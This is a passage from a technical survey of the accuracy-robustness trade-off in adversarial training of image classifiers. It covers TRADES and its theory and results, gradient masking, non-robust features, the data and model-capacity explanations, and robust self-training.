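The conflict depends on the strips being about as narrow as the distance the adversary can move an input. If the strips stay 0.1 wide and the budget is cut to 0.01, only points within 0.01 of one of the nine borders are at risk. The Bayes-optimal classifier then has a robust error of 18%, compared with 50% for the constant classifier, and still makes no errors on unmodified inputs. The constant classifier is more robust only when the budget exceeds about 0.028, more than a quarter of a strip's width.

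In the full-strength version of the strip example, the adversary has a budget of 0.1 and can move any input to a point where the other label is the true one. Robust error still uses the original label, so it counts the perfect classifier as wrong for labeling the new point correctly. The example therefore violates the usual assumption that an allowed perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged.

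The identity does not imply a trade-off between natural error and boundary error, because both can be zero. Suppose that all the inputs labelled −1 lie in one block, all those labelled +1 lie in another, and the gap between the blocks is wider than 2ε. A classifier with its boundary in the middle of the gap makes no mistakes, with or without an attack.

Robustness is harder to achieve when the data have no gap. Zhang and colleagues studied a family of smooth distributions that includes the normal distribution. They proved that, for any classifier that assigns each label to half of the inputs, the share of inputs near the boundary grows at least in proportion to ε when ε is small. Some vulnerability is therefore unavoidable in these cases, but this doesn't imply a conflict with accuracy, since the boundary with the fewest inputs near it may also be the most accurate one.

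### From counting mistakes to a loss

Both terms of the identity count mistakes, so gradient-based training cannot reduce them directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced each count with a surrogate loss φ, a smoother function that is large when its argument is negative and small when it is clearly positive. For natural error the argument is the margin y·f(x). The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), and exp(−margin) are two such functions.

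A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it also leads to the right predictions. A loss that meets this condition is called classification-calibrated. Whenever one label is more likely than the other, any score whose sign does not match the likelier label must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. Take an input for which the label is +1 in 80% of cases. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A score of zero or below has an expected loss of at least 1.0, so choosing the wrong sign adds at least 0.6 to the expected loss. It also raises the error by 0.6, from 20% to 80%.

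A function called ψ gives the least extra loss that must come with a given amount of extra error. For the hinge loss, the two amounts are equal. For the exponential loss, 0.6 of extra error may come with as little as 0.2 of extra loss. The inverse function, ψ⁻¹, gives the most extra error that a given extra loss allows.

Theorem 3.1 combines these pieces. For any distribution, any score function f, any λ above zero, and any non-negative calibrated loss with φ(0) ≥ 1,

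robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹( Rφ(f) − Rφ* ) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ],

where x′ ranges over all inputs within ε of x. R* is the lowest natural error that any classifier could have, Rφ(f) is the expected surrogate loss on unmodified inputs, and Rφ* is its lowest possible value.

The first term on the right is an upper bound on the excess natural error, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed earlier. The second is an upper bound on the boundary error. If a perturbation changes the sign of the score, the product f(x)·f(x′) is negative and φ is at least 1, so the average of φ is at least the share of inputs whose prediction can change. The second term does not use the label y, because it only compares the classifier's output on an input with its output on a nearby input.

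This step makes the bound larger than necessary. A misclassified input near the boundary counts in both terms of the bound, but only once in the identity. With the hinge loss, an input whose prediction cannot change still adds a penalty if the product of the scores, divided by λ, is below 1.

### What the tightness of the bound means

Zhang and colleagues proved a companion result, Theorem 3.2, for losses that fall to zero as the margin grows. For any excess error between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a score function and a λ for which the two sides of the bound are arbitrarily close. Therefore, no uniformly tighter bound can hold for every distribution and every classifier. The bound may still be far too high for a particular network on a particular dataset.

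The case their proof constructs is also rather special. It has only two possible inputs, and the classifier gives both negative scores. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary for an adversary to cross, so its boundary error is zero and all its error is natural error. As λ shrinks, the second term of the bound then goes to zero. The proof shows that the part of the bound that limits natural error cannot be improved in general, but it doesn't test the new part, which concerns robustness.

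The TRADES paper also tests the bound on real data, using a small network that distinguished handwritten ones from threes at ε = 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by only 0.006 to 0.007, but the measured robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was supposed to limit. Because the task is so easy, the small difference is weak evidence of how the bound behaves on photographs.

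### The TRADES objective

TRADES trains a network to make the two parts of the bound small together:

min over f of E[ φ(y·f(x)) + max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ].

Zhang and colleagues left out ψ⁻¹ to keep the method simple and relied on λ to compensate. When λ is large, the second term is nearly constant, so training optimizes accuracy on unmodified inputs. Changes of prediction are heavily penalized when λ is small. In the strip example, the solution moves from the Bayes-optimal classifier to the constant one as λ decreases from very large to very small.

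For more than two labels, they replaced φ with the cross-entropy L and moved λ outside the loss:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. The weight 1/λ, which later papers often call β, sets how much the second term counts. The theorems cover only two labels, and Zhang and colleagues present the extension to more labels as a heuristic. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version of TRADES that people use, although its form comes from the bound.

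Implementations now usually measure the change in prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. *SORA* (2026), a paper on more efficient adversarial training, describes the usual settings for CIFAR-10 as KL divergence, ten PGD steps and a weight of 6. Researchers have also applied the method to medical data, as in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026).

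### One training step

In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, each update of the network went as follows.

1. Take 128 training images and add a tiny amount of random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On the original image the two predictions agree exactly, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Without the noise, the search would have no direction in which to start.
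2. Search for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. Run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031 (almost the same as 8/255), using the difference between the two predictions in place of the loss on the label.
3. Add the ordinary loss on the unmodified image to the weighted difference between the two predictions, and change the network's weights to lower the total.

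Ordinary adversarial training compares the model's prediction on the perturbed image with the label, both when searching for the perturbation and when updating the model. It never compares that prediction with the one on the original image. Zhang and colleagues argued that this objective may be a loose bound on robust error in complex problems and may not capture the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

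Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES can assign very different losses to the same predictions. Suppose there are two labels, and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed image. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the 0.6 and assigns a loss of 0.51. TRADES with a KL weight of 6 assigns 0.11 for the original image and 1.36 for the change in prediction, 1.46 in all. If a second network gives 0.6 on both images, both methods assign it a loss of 0.51.

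The second network is less confident about the original image and no better on the perturbed one, yet its TRADES loss is much lower. When training cannot raise the 0.6 confidence on the perturbed image, it can still reduce the loss by lowering confidence on the original. Standard accuracy plausibly drops when training does the same to images that the network only just classifies correctly.

The methods also differ on images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training pulls the perturbed prediction towards the correct label. The TRADES penalty pulls it towards the network's own mistaken prediction, so only the first term of the TRADES loss pushes the network to correct the mistake. But a penalty that needs no label can also be used on unlabelled images, which several groups had begun to exploit by 2019.

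### How much robustness a point of accuracy buys

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of changing the weight 1/λ. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. The errors below are calculated from their accuracies using the identity, and all figures are percentages.

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
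|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 10.44 | 51.85 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 12.09 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 14.78 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 16.18 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 17.10 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

As the weight rises, each point of standard accuracy lost brings a much smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.30 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.15, or about four points gained for each point lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 5.29 points and raises robust accuracy by only 5.96. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers standard accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39, a gain about as large as the spread Zhang and colleagues report between runs.

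The error columns show that the gains in robust accuracy shrink because natural error rises as boundary error falls. Between weights of 4 and 5, boundary error falls by 1.57 points, but natural error rises by 1.18, which offsets about three quarters of the improvement. The gap between standard and robust accuracy measures only boundary error, so that gap alone would suggest steady progress.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the trade-off was much smaller. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.56 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

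The sweep supports the idea of a trade-off more directly than the strip example does, because it uses real images. But every row comes from the same network, data and method, with one setting changed. A different network or more data could change how much accuracy is lost in gaining robustness.

### Results on a larger network

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used WRN-34-10, a much wider network of the kind Mądry and colleagues had used. They compared the CIFAR-10 results of TRADES with those of Mądry and colleagues under a 20-step PGD attack.

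| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.29% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

With a weight of 6, TRADES had 2.4 points lower standard accuracy than the earlier method and 9.6 points higher robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 10.4 points lower than with ordinary training, or about 1,040 more mistakes on a test set of 10,000 unmodified images.

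The result with a weight of 1 may be more informative, because it beats the earlier adversarial training method on both standard and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the earlier method and got 85.49% standard accuracy and 47.66% robust accuracy. Compared with that, TRADES with a weight of 6 gained 9 points of robust accuracy and lost about half a point of standard accuracy. Some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training before 2019 was therefore due to the training method, though the data may also impose some loss.

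The search for the worst perturbation was essential. Stability training, a 2016 method by Zheng and colleagues, also penalises changes in the prediction, but it compares each image with a copy that has random noise added. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same wide network this way, it had 94.64% standard accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

The results also depended on the attack. Two older attacks, L-BFGS and C&W, left the weight-6 network with more than 81% accuracy, compared with 56.61% under PGD. They also reversed the ranking, putting the weight-1 network about 3 points ahead, because accuracy under an attack that rarely succeeds mostly reflects standard accuracy.

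The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge provided a more independent test. It used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The five best entries from the attack track tried to fool the defending models using only their predicted labels, and the organisers scored each defence by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that made it fail. Zhang and colleagues' entry, trained with TRADES, came first among roughly 2,000 submissions, with an average 11.41% higher than the runner-up's. This confirmed that its robustness was not limited to attacks they had chosen themselves. The competition did not report standard accuracy separately, so its results are not evidence about the trade-off.

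### Later tests with stronger attacks

AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of both methods but did not change their order. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the released CIFAR-10 TRADES model with a weight of 6, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.43% under a 1,000-step attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues lost a similar amount, so TRADES kept a lead of about 9 points. On MNIST, the TRADES model's robust accuracy fell from 95.60% to 92.83%.

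Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on new images can peak and then decline as adversarial training continues. They recommended early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on held-out data. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the model from Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.34% standard accuracy, slightly ahead of TRADES on both. Much of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues had measured may therefore be available from ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. Croce and Hein mostly tested models as released, without matching the networks or the training, so their comparison cannot show how much the loss function contributes.

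*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) later made a more controlled comparison of the two losses for networks that start from pretrained weights. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, using the same search for perturbations with either loss, and tested them on clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and common corruptions. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The two losses performed about equally for networks built on attention, the mechanism behind transformers. TRADES also needs more memory, because existing implementations store the network's computations for the original and the perturbed image at once.

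### When TRADES overstates robustness

The penalty in TRADES has a weakness unrelated to the trade-off. It is low whenever the search fails to change the prediction, and a search can fail either because the prediction is stable or because the gradients point the search in the wrong direction. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some training runs produce networks whose gradients mislead the search. They trained ResNet-18 repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed. These are two of the runs, both with a penalty weight of 3.

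| Run | Standard accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

The unstable network's robust accuracy is at most about half that of the regular network. It appears to escape the trade-off because it scores higher on the measures that most people watch during training, standard accuracy and accuracy under PGD. Most of the drop in accuracy came from Square Attack, which reduced it to 12.15% without using gradients, a classic sign of gradient masking.

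Li and colleagues called a run unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, all 30 runs with a weight of 1 were unstable, across three batch sizes. With a weight of 3, 10 out of 10 runs were unstable for batches of 128 images, 7 out of 10 for 256 and none for 512. With a weight of 6, one run in 30 was unstable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the instability at a weight of 3 but not at a weight of 1.

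The problem was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at a weight of 1 and none at 3 or 6. The released model that Croce and Hein tested, which used a weight of 6, also shows no sign of it, since Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks against it. Zhang and colleagues' results at low weights are less certain, because they tested those networks only with PGD. If masking inflated some of those figures, the true gain from raising the weight would be larger than the table shows.

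Li and colleagues traced the masking to the KL term, which compares the two predictions. When a run became unstable, the gradient of this term spiked while that of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy was even higher on the perturbed training images than on the originals, which should not happen if the perturbations are harmful. They concluded that the network had overfitted to the method used to find perturbations during training. An older method called adversarial logit pairing, which also pulls the outputs for the original and perturbed images together, had fallen out of use because it hid weaknesses from gradient-based attacks in a similar way.

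Some runs recovered on their own. A difficult batch seemed to cause one large change to the weights, which moved the network out of the region where the gradients were useless. Li and colleagues propose provoking such a change deliberately. After every epoch, they use the gradient at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. This value is close to zero when the attack has found a maximum and high when the loss surface is too jagged to find one. If it exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also do not keep the network from any epoch in which the value was too high.

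On the unstable seeds, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as the 20.09% of the regular runs. Standard accuracy fell from 54.24% to 52.90%, so the unstable networks' apparent advantage disappeared along with the masking. The check adds little computation because it reuses the attack that already runs on the validation images. The evidence for the remedy comes from one network and one dataset.

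Li and colleagues argue that nobody should fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for tasks with many classes. Their counts support a narrower warning, since the usual weight of 6 was nearly always safe. The danger is greatest at low weights, which are the natural choice for anyone who wants some robustness without giving up much standard accuracy. When Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as practitioners normally do, networks with a weight of 1 averaged 62.73% standard accuracy and 28.80% accuracy under PGD, but only 4.82% under AutoAttack.

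## Whether the trade-off is inherent

The claim that the trade-off is inherent, and not a product of one network or training method, rests on three premises:

1. Real data contain features that predict the label but that a perturbation within the budget ε can reverse.
2. Because of these features, no classifier can be robust and also as accurate as the best ordinary classifier.
3. Trained networks lose accuracy for this reason, and not because of too little data or a flaw in the training.

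Tsipras and colleagues built the first two into their constructed task, but for photographs each premise needs its own evidence.

### Predictive features that an adversary can reverse

The best evidence for such features in photographs comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

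E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero,

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

A non-robust feature meets only the first condition. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs by building a training set in which only those features could help.

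1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t. One version of the experiment chooses t at random, and the other follows a fixed rule, such as cat for every dog and ship for every cat.
3. Search for a small perturbation that makes the ordinary network classify the image as t.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t. A picture of a dog may now carry the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
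5. Train a new network on these pairs alone, in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

The new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it reached good accuracy on the original test set. So the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs.

The fixed rule makes the experiment more convincing. With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its new label, but the perturbation might slightly strengthen some robust features of the target class. Under the fixed rule, the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that relied on it would learn to label dogs as cats and so misclassify real dogs. Any accuracy on the original test images must therefore come from features that the small perturbation changed.

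In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image and adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until both produced similar activations in a trained network's last layer before the output. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced classifiers with good standard accuracy. The classifier had some robustness when the activations came from an adversarially trained network, but almost none when they came from an ordinary network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* later applied the relabelling experiment to medical data.

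These results show that non-robust features also work on new images, which is evidence against the idea that networks learn them only by overfitting. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the trade-off reported in 2018 as accuracy gained from "overfitting on spurious signals", but that description fits the relabelling result poorly. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that non-robust features cause every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. A network trained on those examples does not learn to classify ordinary images.

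In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to calling these patterns features at all. (This is not the group that examined TRADES.) They argue that a useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. A backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images of one class, also predicts the label, but it doesn't describe the object.

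Li and colleagues rebuilt the companion datasets and trained networks on them in four ways. Ordinary supervised learning uses labels, while the other three methods learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

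On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust images gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy with supervised learning, 14.1% with a diffusion model and 7.4% with contrastive learning. The robust images gave 88.0%, 86.1% and 77.5%, in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 30.7% for the non-robust images and 79.1% for the robust ones. Adversarial examples made for one learning method also rarely fooled networks trained with another.

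Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning. This matters less for the trade-off than their title suggests, because the networks that lose accuracy are supervised classifiers, and for those the features do predict the label. They also tested the companion datasets but not the relabelled images, so the relabelling experiment, the stronger of the two, still stands. Their work does weaken the other half of the original account, since removing non-robust features from the data may not be enough to make a network robust. Networks trained on the robust images had limited robustness under AutoAttack, and almost none when they learned without labels.

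### Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists

The second premise is false wherever robust features can replace the non-robust ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets, because images of different classes are too far apart for adversarial perturbations of the usual size to close the gap.

The argument uses a property called r-separation, which means that any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. Theorem 4.4 says that for such data some classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% against perturbations of size r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearer class. In symbols, it uses the sign of

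f(x) = ( distance from x to the −1 class − distance from x to the +1 class ) / 2r.

If an adversary moves an input of class +1 by less than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the other, so f stays positive. A move of length s changes each distance by at most s, and so changes f by at most s/r. In the theorem's terms, f is locally Lipschitz, and this limit on its slope protects it from small perturbations.

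The measured distances between classes exceed the usual ε, so robustness and accuracy are compatible for the images in these datasets. This is good evidence that photographs do not resemble the 2019 strip example, where the classes were too close together, but it is weak evidence of what training can achieve.

Constructing the classifier in the theorem requires knowing where each class lies, including the images in the test set. If all the labels in a dataset were shuffled, images with different labels would still be separated, provided that no two images were nearly identical, and the theorem would still guarantee a perfectly robust classifier. Yet no method could learn to predict shuffled labels on new images. Separation therefore shows that some function fits the collected images robustly, but not that the training images contain enough information to find it.

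The usual methods can fail to find a robust classifier even when the training data determine one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates this with artificial data in which the two labels alternate in slabs along each input coordinate. Some coordinates have five slabs, while others have seven and are harder to use. A classifier must use both kinds to be fully robust against larger ℓ2 perturbations.

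At small perturbation budgets, adversarially trained networks relied entirely on the five-slab coordinates. Scrambling those coordinates reduced accuracy to 50%, while scrambling the seven-slab coordinates had no effect. At larger budgets, adversarial training produced a trivial classifier with 50% standard and 50% robust accuracy, even though the data still allowed a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.

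### When a small change alters the correct label

Both arguments so far assume that a perturbation within the budget doesn't change the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small perturbations that do change the correct label but leave the model's prediction the same. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, which change the prediction but not the correct label.

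Suppose a model comes with a proof that it answers "3" for every image within some distance of a handwritten 3. If a person can turn that 3 into an 8 by adding a few strokes within that distance, the model must label the 8 as a 3, which is wrong even though the proof is valid. Tramèr and colleagues found such changes for leading adversarially trained models and for models with such proofs, and asked people to confirm that the class had changed. They showed that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models more vulnerable to these changes.

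They trace the problem to features that are too robust. In a standard dataset, a feature may keep predicting the original label even after an edit has changed what the image shows, because the dataset contains no such edited images. A model can then ignore the edit without losing measured accuracy. The lack of these images also weakens the argument from separation. The distance from an image to the nearest one of another class depends on which images the dataset contains, and a smaller edit may be enough to change the class.

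At a perturbation budget of 8/255, people still see the same object in a colour photograph, so a change in the correct label is unlikely to explain the accuracy that robust models lose on CIFAR-10. It is a more plausible explanation for large budgets on simple images, and for tasks where a faint detail decides the label.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) concludes that the usual definition of robustness causes the trade-off. That definition requires invariance, meaning the model gives the same answer at every point within the budget. The paper instead proposes the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which requires the model's label probabilities to follow the true ones as they change from point to point.

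A blurred picture might have a 90% probability of showing a cat, and a perturbed version of it only 60%. The usual robust loss compares the model's prediction on the perturbed version with the original's label, which pulls the prediction towards 90%. SCORE compares the prediction with the perturbed version's own probability of 60%. A model that gave the true probabilities everywhere would have a SCORE of zero, but it would not minimise the usual robust loss, so the usual definition can count it as lacking robustness.

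The new definition removes the conflict in principle, but nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed image, so any training method has to estimate them. The definition also doesn't change existing networks, so one with 80% standard accuracy still misclassifies one in five ordinary images.

### Too few examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may miss it because there is too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that even for a simple data distribution, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. The result holds for every training algorithm and every type of model, because the smaller sample doesn't contain the necessary information. Their experiments on popular image datasets showed a similar gap.

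However, the result explains why an adversarially trained network may have low robust accuracy, but does not directly explain why it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that whether more data closes the gap in standard accuracy depends on the size of the perturbations. If they are large enough to change the correct label, a gap remains even with unlimited data. If they are smaller, the gap first widens as the training set grows, then narrows towards zero. An experiment that only doubles a small dataset could therefore find that more data widens the gap.

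Some of the extra data needed for robust learning can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) used unlabelled images to reduce a stability term that, like the TRADES penalty, can be computed without labels. They also showed that, for the kind of distribution Schmidt and colleagues studied, robust learning becomes almost as easy as ordinary learning with enough unlabelled data.

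### Correct examples that mislead the learner

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how adversarial training with too little data can reduce standard accuracy, even when every perturbed example has the right label and a model with no standard or robust error exists.

They study linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, with more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and the learning algorithm picks the shortest one. The numbers below are one case of their three-dimensional example.

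The true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner sees one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1), which ignores the first two coordinates. The learner then sees a perturbed input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

With the new example, the learner correctly infers that the weights on x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, but it splits the total equally, although all of it belongs to x₁. The effect on average error depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 9. The perturbed example then raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.5. If both variances were 1, it would cut the error from 1 to 0.5. In this setup, the perturbed example increases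 the error whenever the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the general formula. Let v be the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the inputs. The extra data reduce the standard error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative. The second can be negative, because a correction in one direction may add error in others. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the error rises by 1.5. Extra data cannot increase the error if all inputs have equal variance and are uncorrelated, or if the data determine every direction. Enough examples will meet the second condition, so the conflict disappears as the data grow.

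A second example is closer to what may happen in a network. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits the smoothest curve through its training points. With few points, that curve is a straight line that follows the staircase fairly well. Adding perturbed copies of each point forces the curve to be flat there, as the real steps are, but the curve then strays far from the staircase where training points are scarce.

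### Robust self-training

This analysis suggests keeping the robust model close to the ordinary one wherever ordinary data are common. Robust self-training does this with unlabelled images. It trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses that network to label the unlabelled ones, and then trains a new network adversarially on both sets. Earlier work had used the method to raise robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues studied its effect on standard accuracy.

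For linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training provably never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model it starts from. Its robust error equals its standard error, which is the lowest value possible. In the three-dimensional example, the method picks the weights that respect the perturbation and keep predictions on ordinary data as close as possible to the first model's. These weights are (0.9, 0.1, 1), with an error of 0.1, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.5 for training on the perturbed example.

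On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, a budget of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
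| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised standard and robust accuracy for both methods. With adversarial training, standard accuracy rose by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. The remaining loss in standard accuracy is larger than it first appears, because unlabelled images also help an ordinary network. The fair comparison is therefore with ordinary self-training, and the loss is then 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the unlabelled images.

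The first network's labels seem to matter. A method that used the same unlabelled images only to make predictions stable reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its standard accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of any method in the table. The stability penalty that Zhai and colleagues recommend may therefore improve robust accuracy without recovering the accuracy lost on ordinary images.

Raghunathan and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest that it would vanish with infinite data. This is an extrapolation, and the gap could instead level off above zero. For small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had higher standard accuracy than ordinary training at every sample size, though it had the benefit of extra unlabelled images.

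The trade-off also depends on the type of perturbation. When the adversary could rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. Standard accuracy also rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training increased robust accuracy to 75.1% and standard accuracy to 95.8%. Anyone who claims that accuracy and robustness conflict in general would have to explain why this kind of robustness did not lower standard accuracy.

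### Models that are too simple

A third possible cause is a model that cannot represent the accurate and robust classifier. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) makes this case with a classification problem that has such a classifier, but not among linear ones. For every linear classifier in the problem,

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1 for some γ above zero.

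If γ were 0.5, a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. A perfectly accurate linear classifier would misclassify every input under attack, whatever the value of γ. A more complex classifier avoids this limit, so the trade-off comes from the model class rather than the data.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains the loss in deep networks, because these networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled training images. The objection is a serious one, but the simplicity-bias experiment shows that it is incomplete. Even if a network can represent a complex robust classifier, it may still learn to rely on simple features during training, and it could then behave like a member of a simpler class.

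### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

Two papers from October 2026 cover the case of unlimited data and loosen the limits on the model to different degrees. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow every possible classifier and study how far the most robust one can be from the Bayes-optimal classifier.

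Theorem 2.3 bounds the Hausdorff distance between the regions of input space that the two classifiers label +1. This distance is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. For a given budget ε, it is at most C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most Cε if the boundary is smooth, where the constant C depends on the data. The theorem assumes that the labels have continuous densities, and that one label overtakes the other at a definite rate as an input crosses the boundary.

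A one-dimensional example shows what the theorem permits. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve centred at −1 in healthy patients and +1 in ill ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of patients are healthy. The most accurate rule diagnoses illness above 0.693. If an adversary can change the measurement by 0.1, the most robust threshold is 0.770. Using this threshold raises the error rate on unaltered measurements only from 11.21% to 11.25%, because a patient whose measurement falls between the two thresholds is almost equally likely to be healthy or ill. If half of the patients were ill, both thresholds would be zero, so the most robust rule would also be the most accurate.

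So for small budgets and smooth data, the unavoidable loss of accuracy is small, but the theorem gives no figure for images. An earlier bound of this kind grew as ε^(1/(d+2)), where ε is the budget and d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that comes to 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The new bound has a much better exponent, but in the smooth case its constant still grows in proportion to d, and nobody knows the constant's value for photographs.

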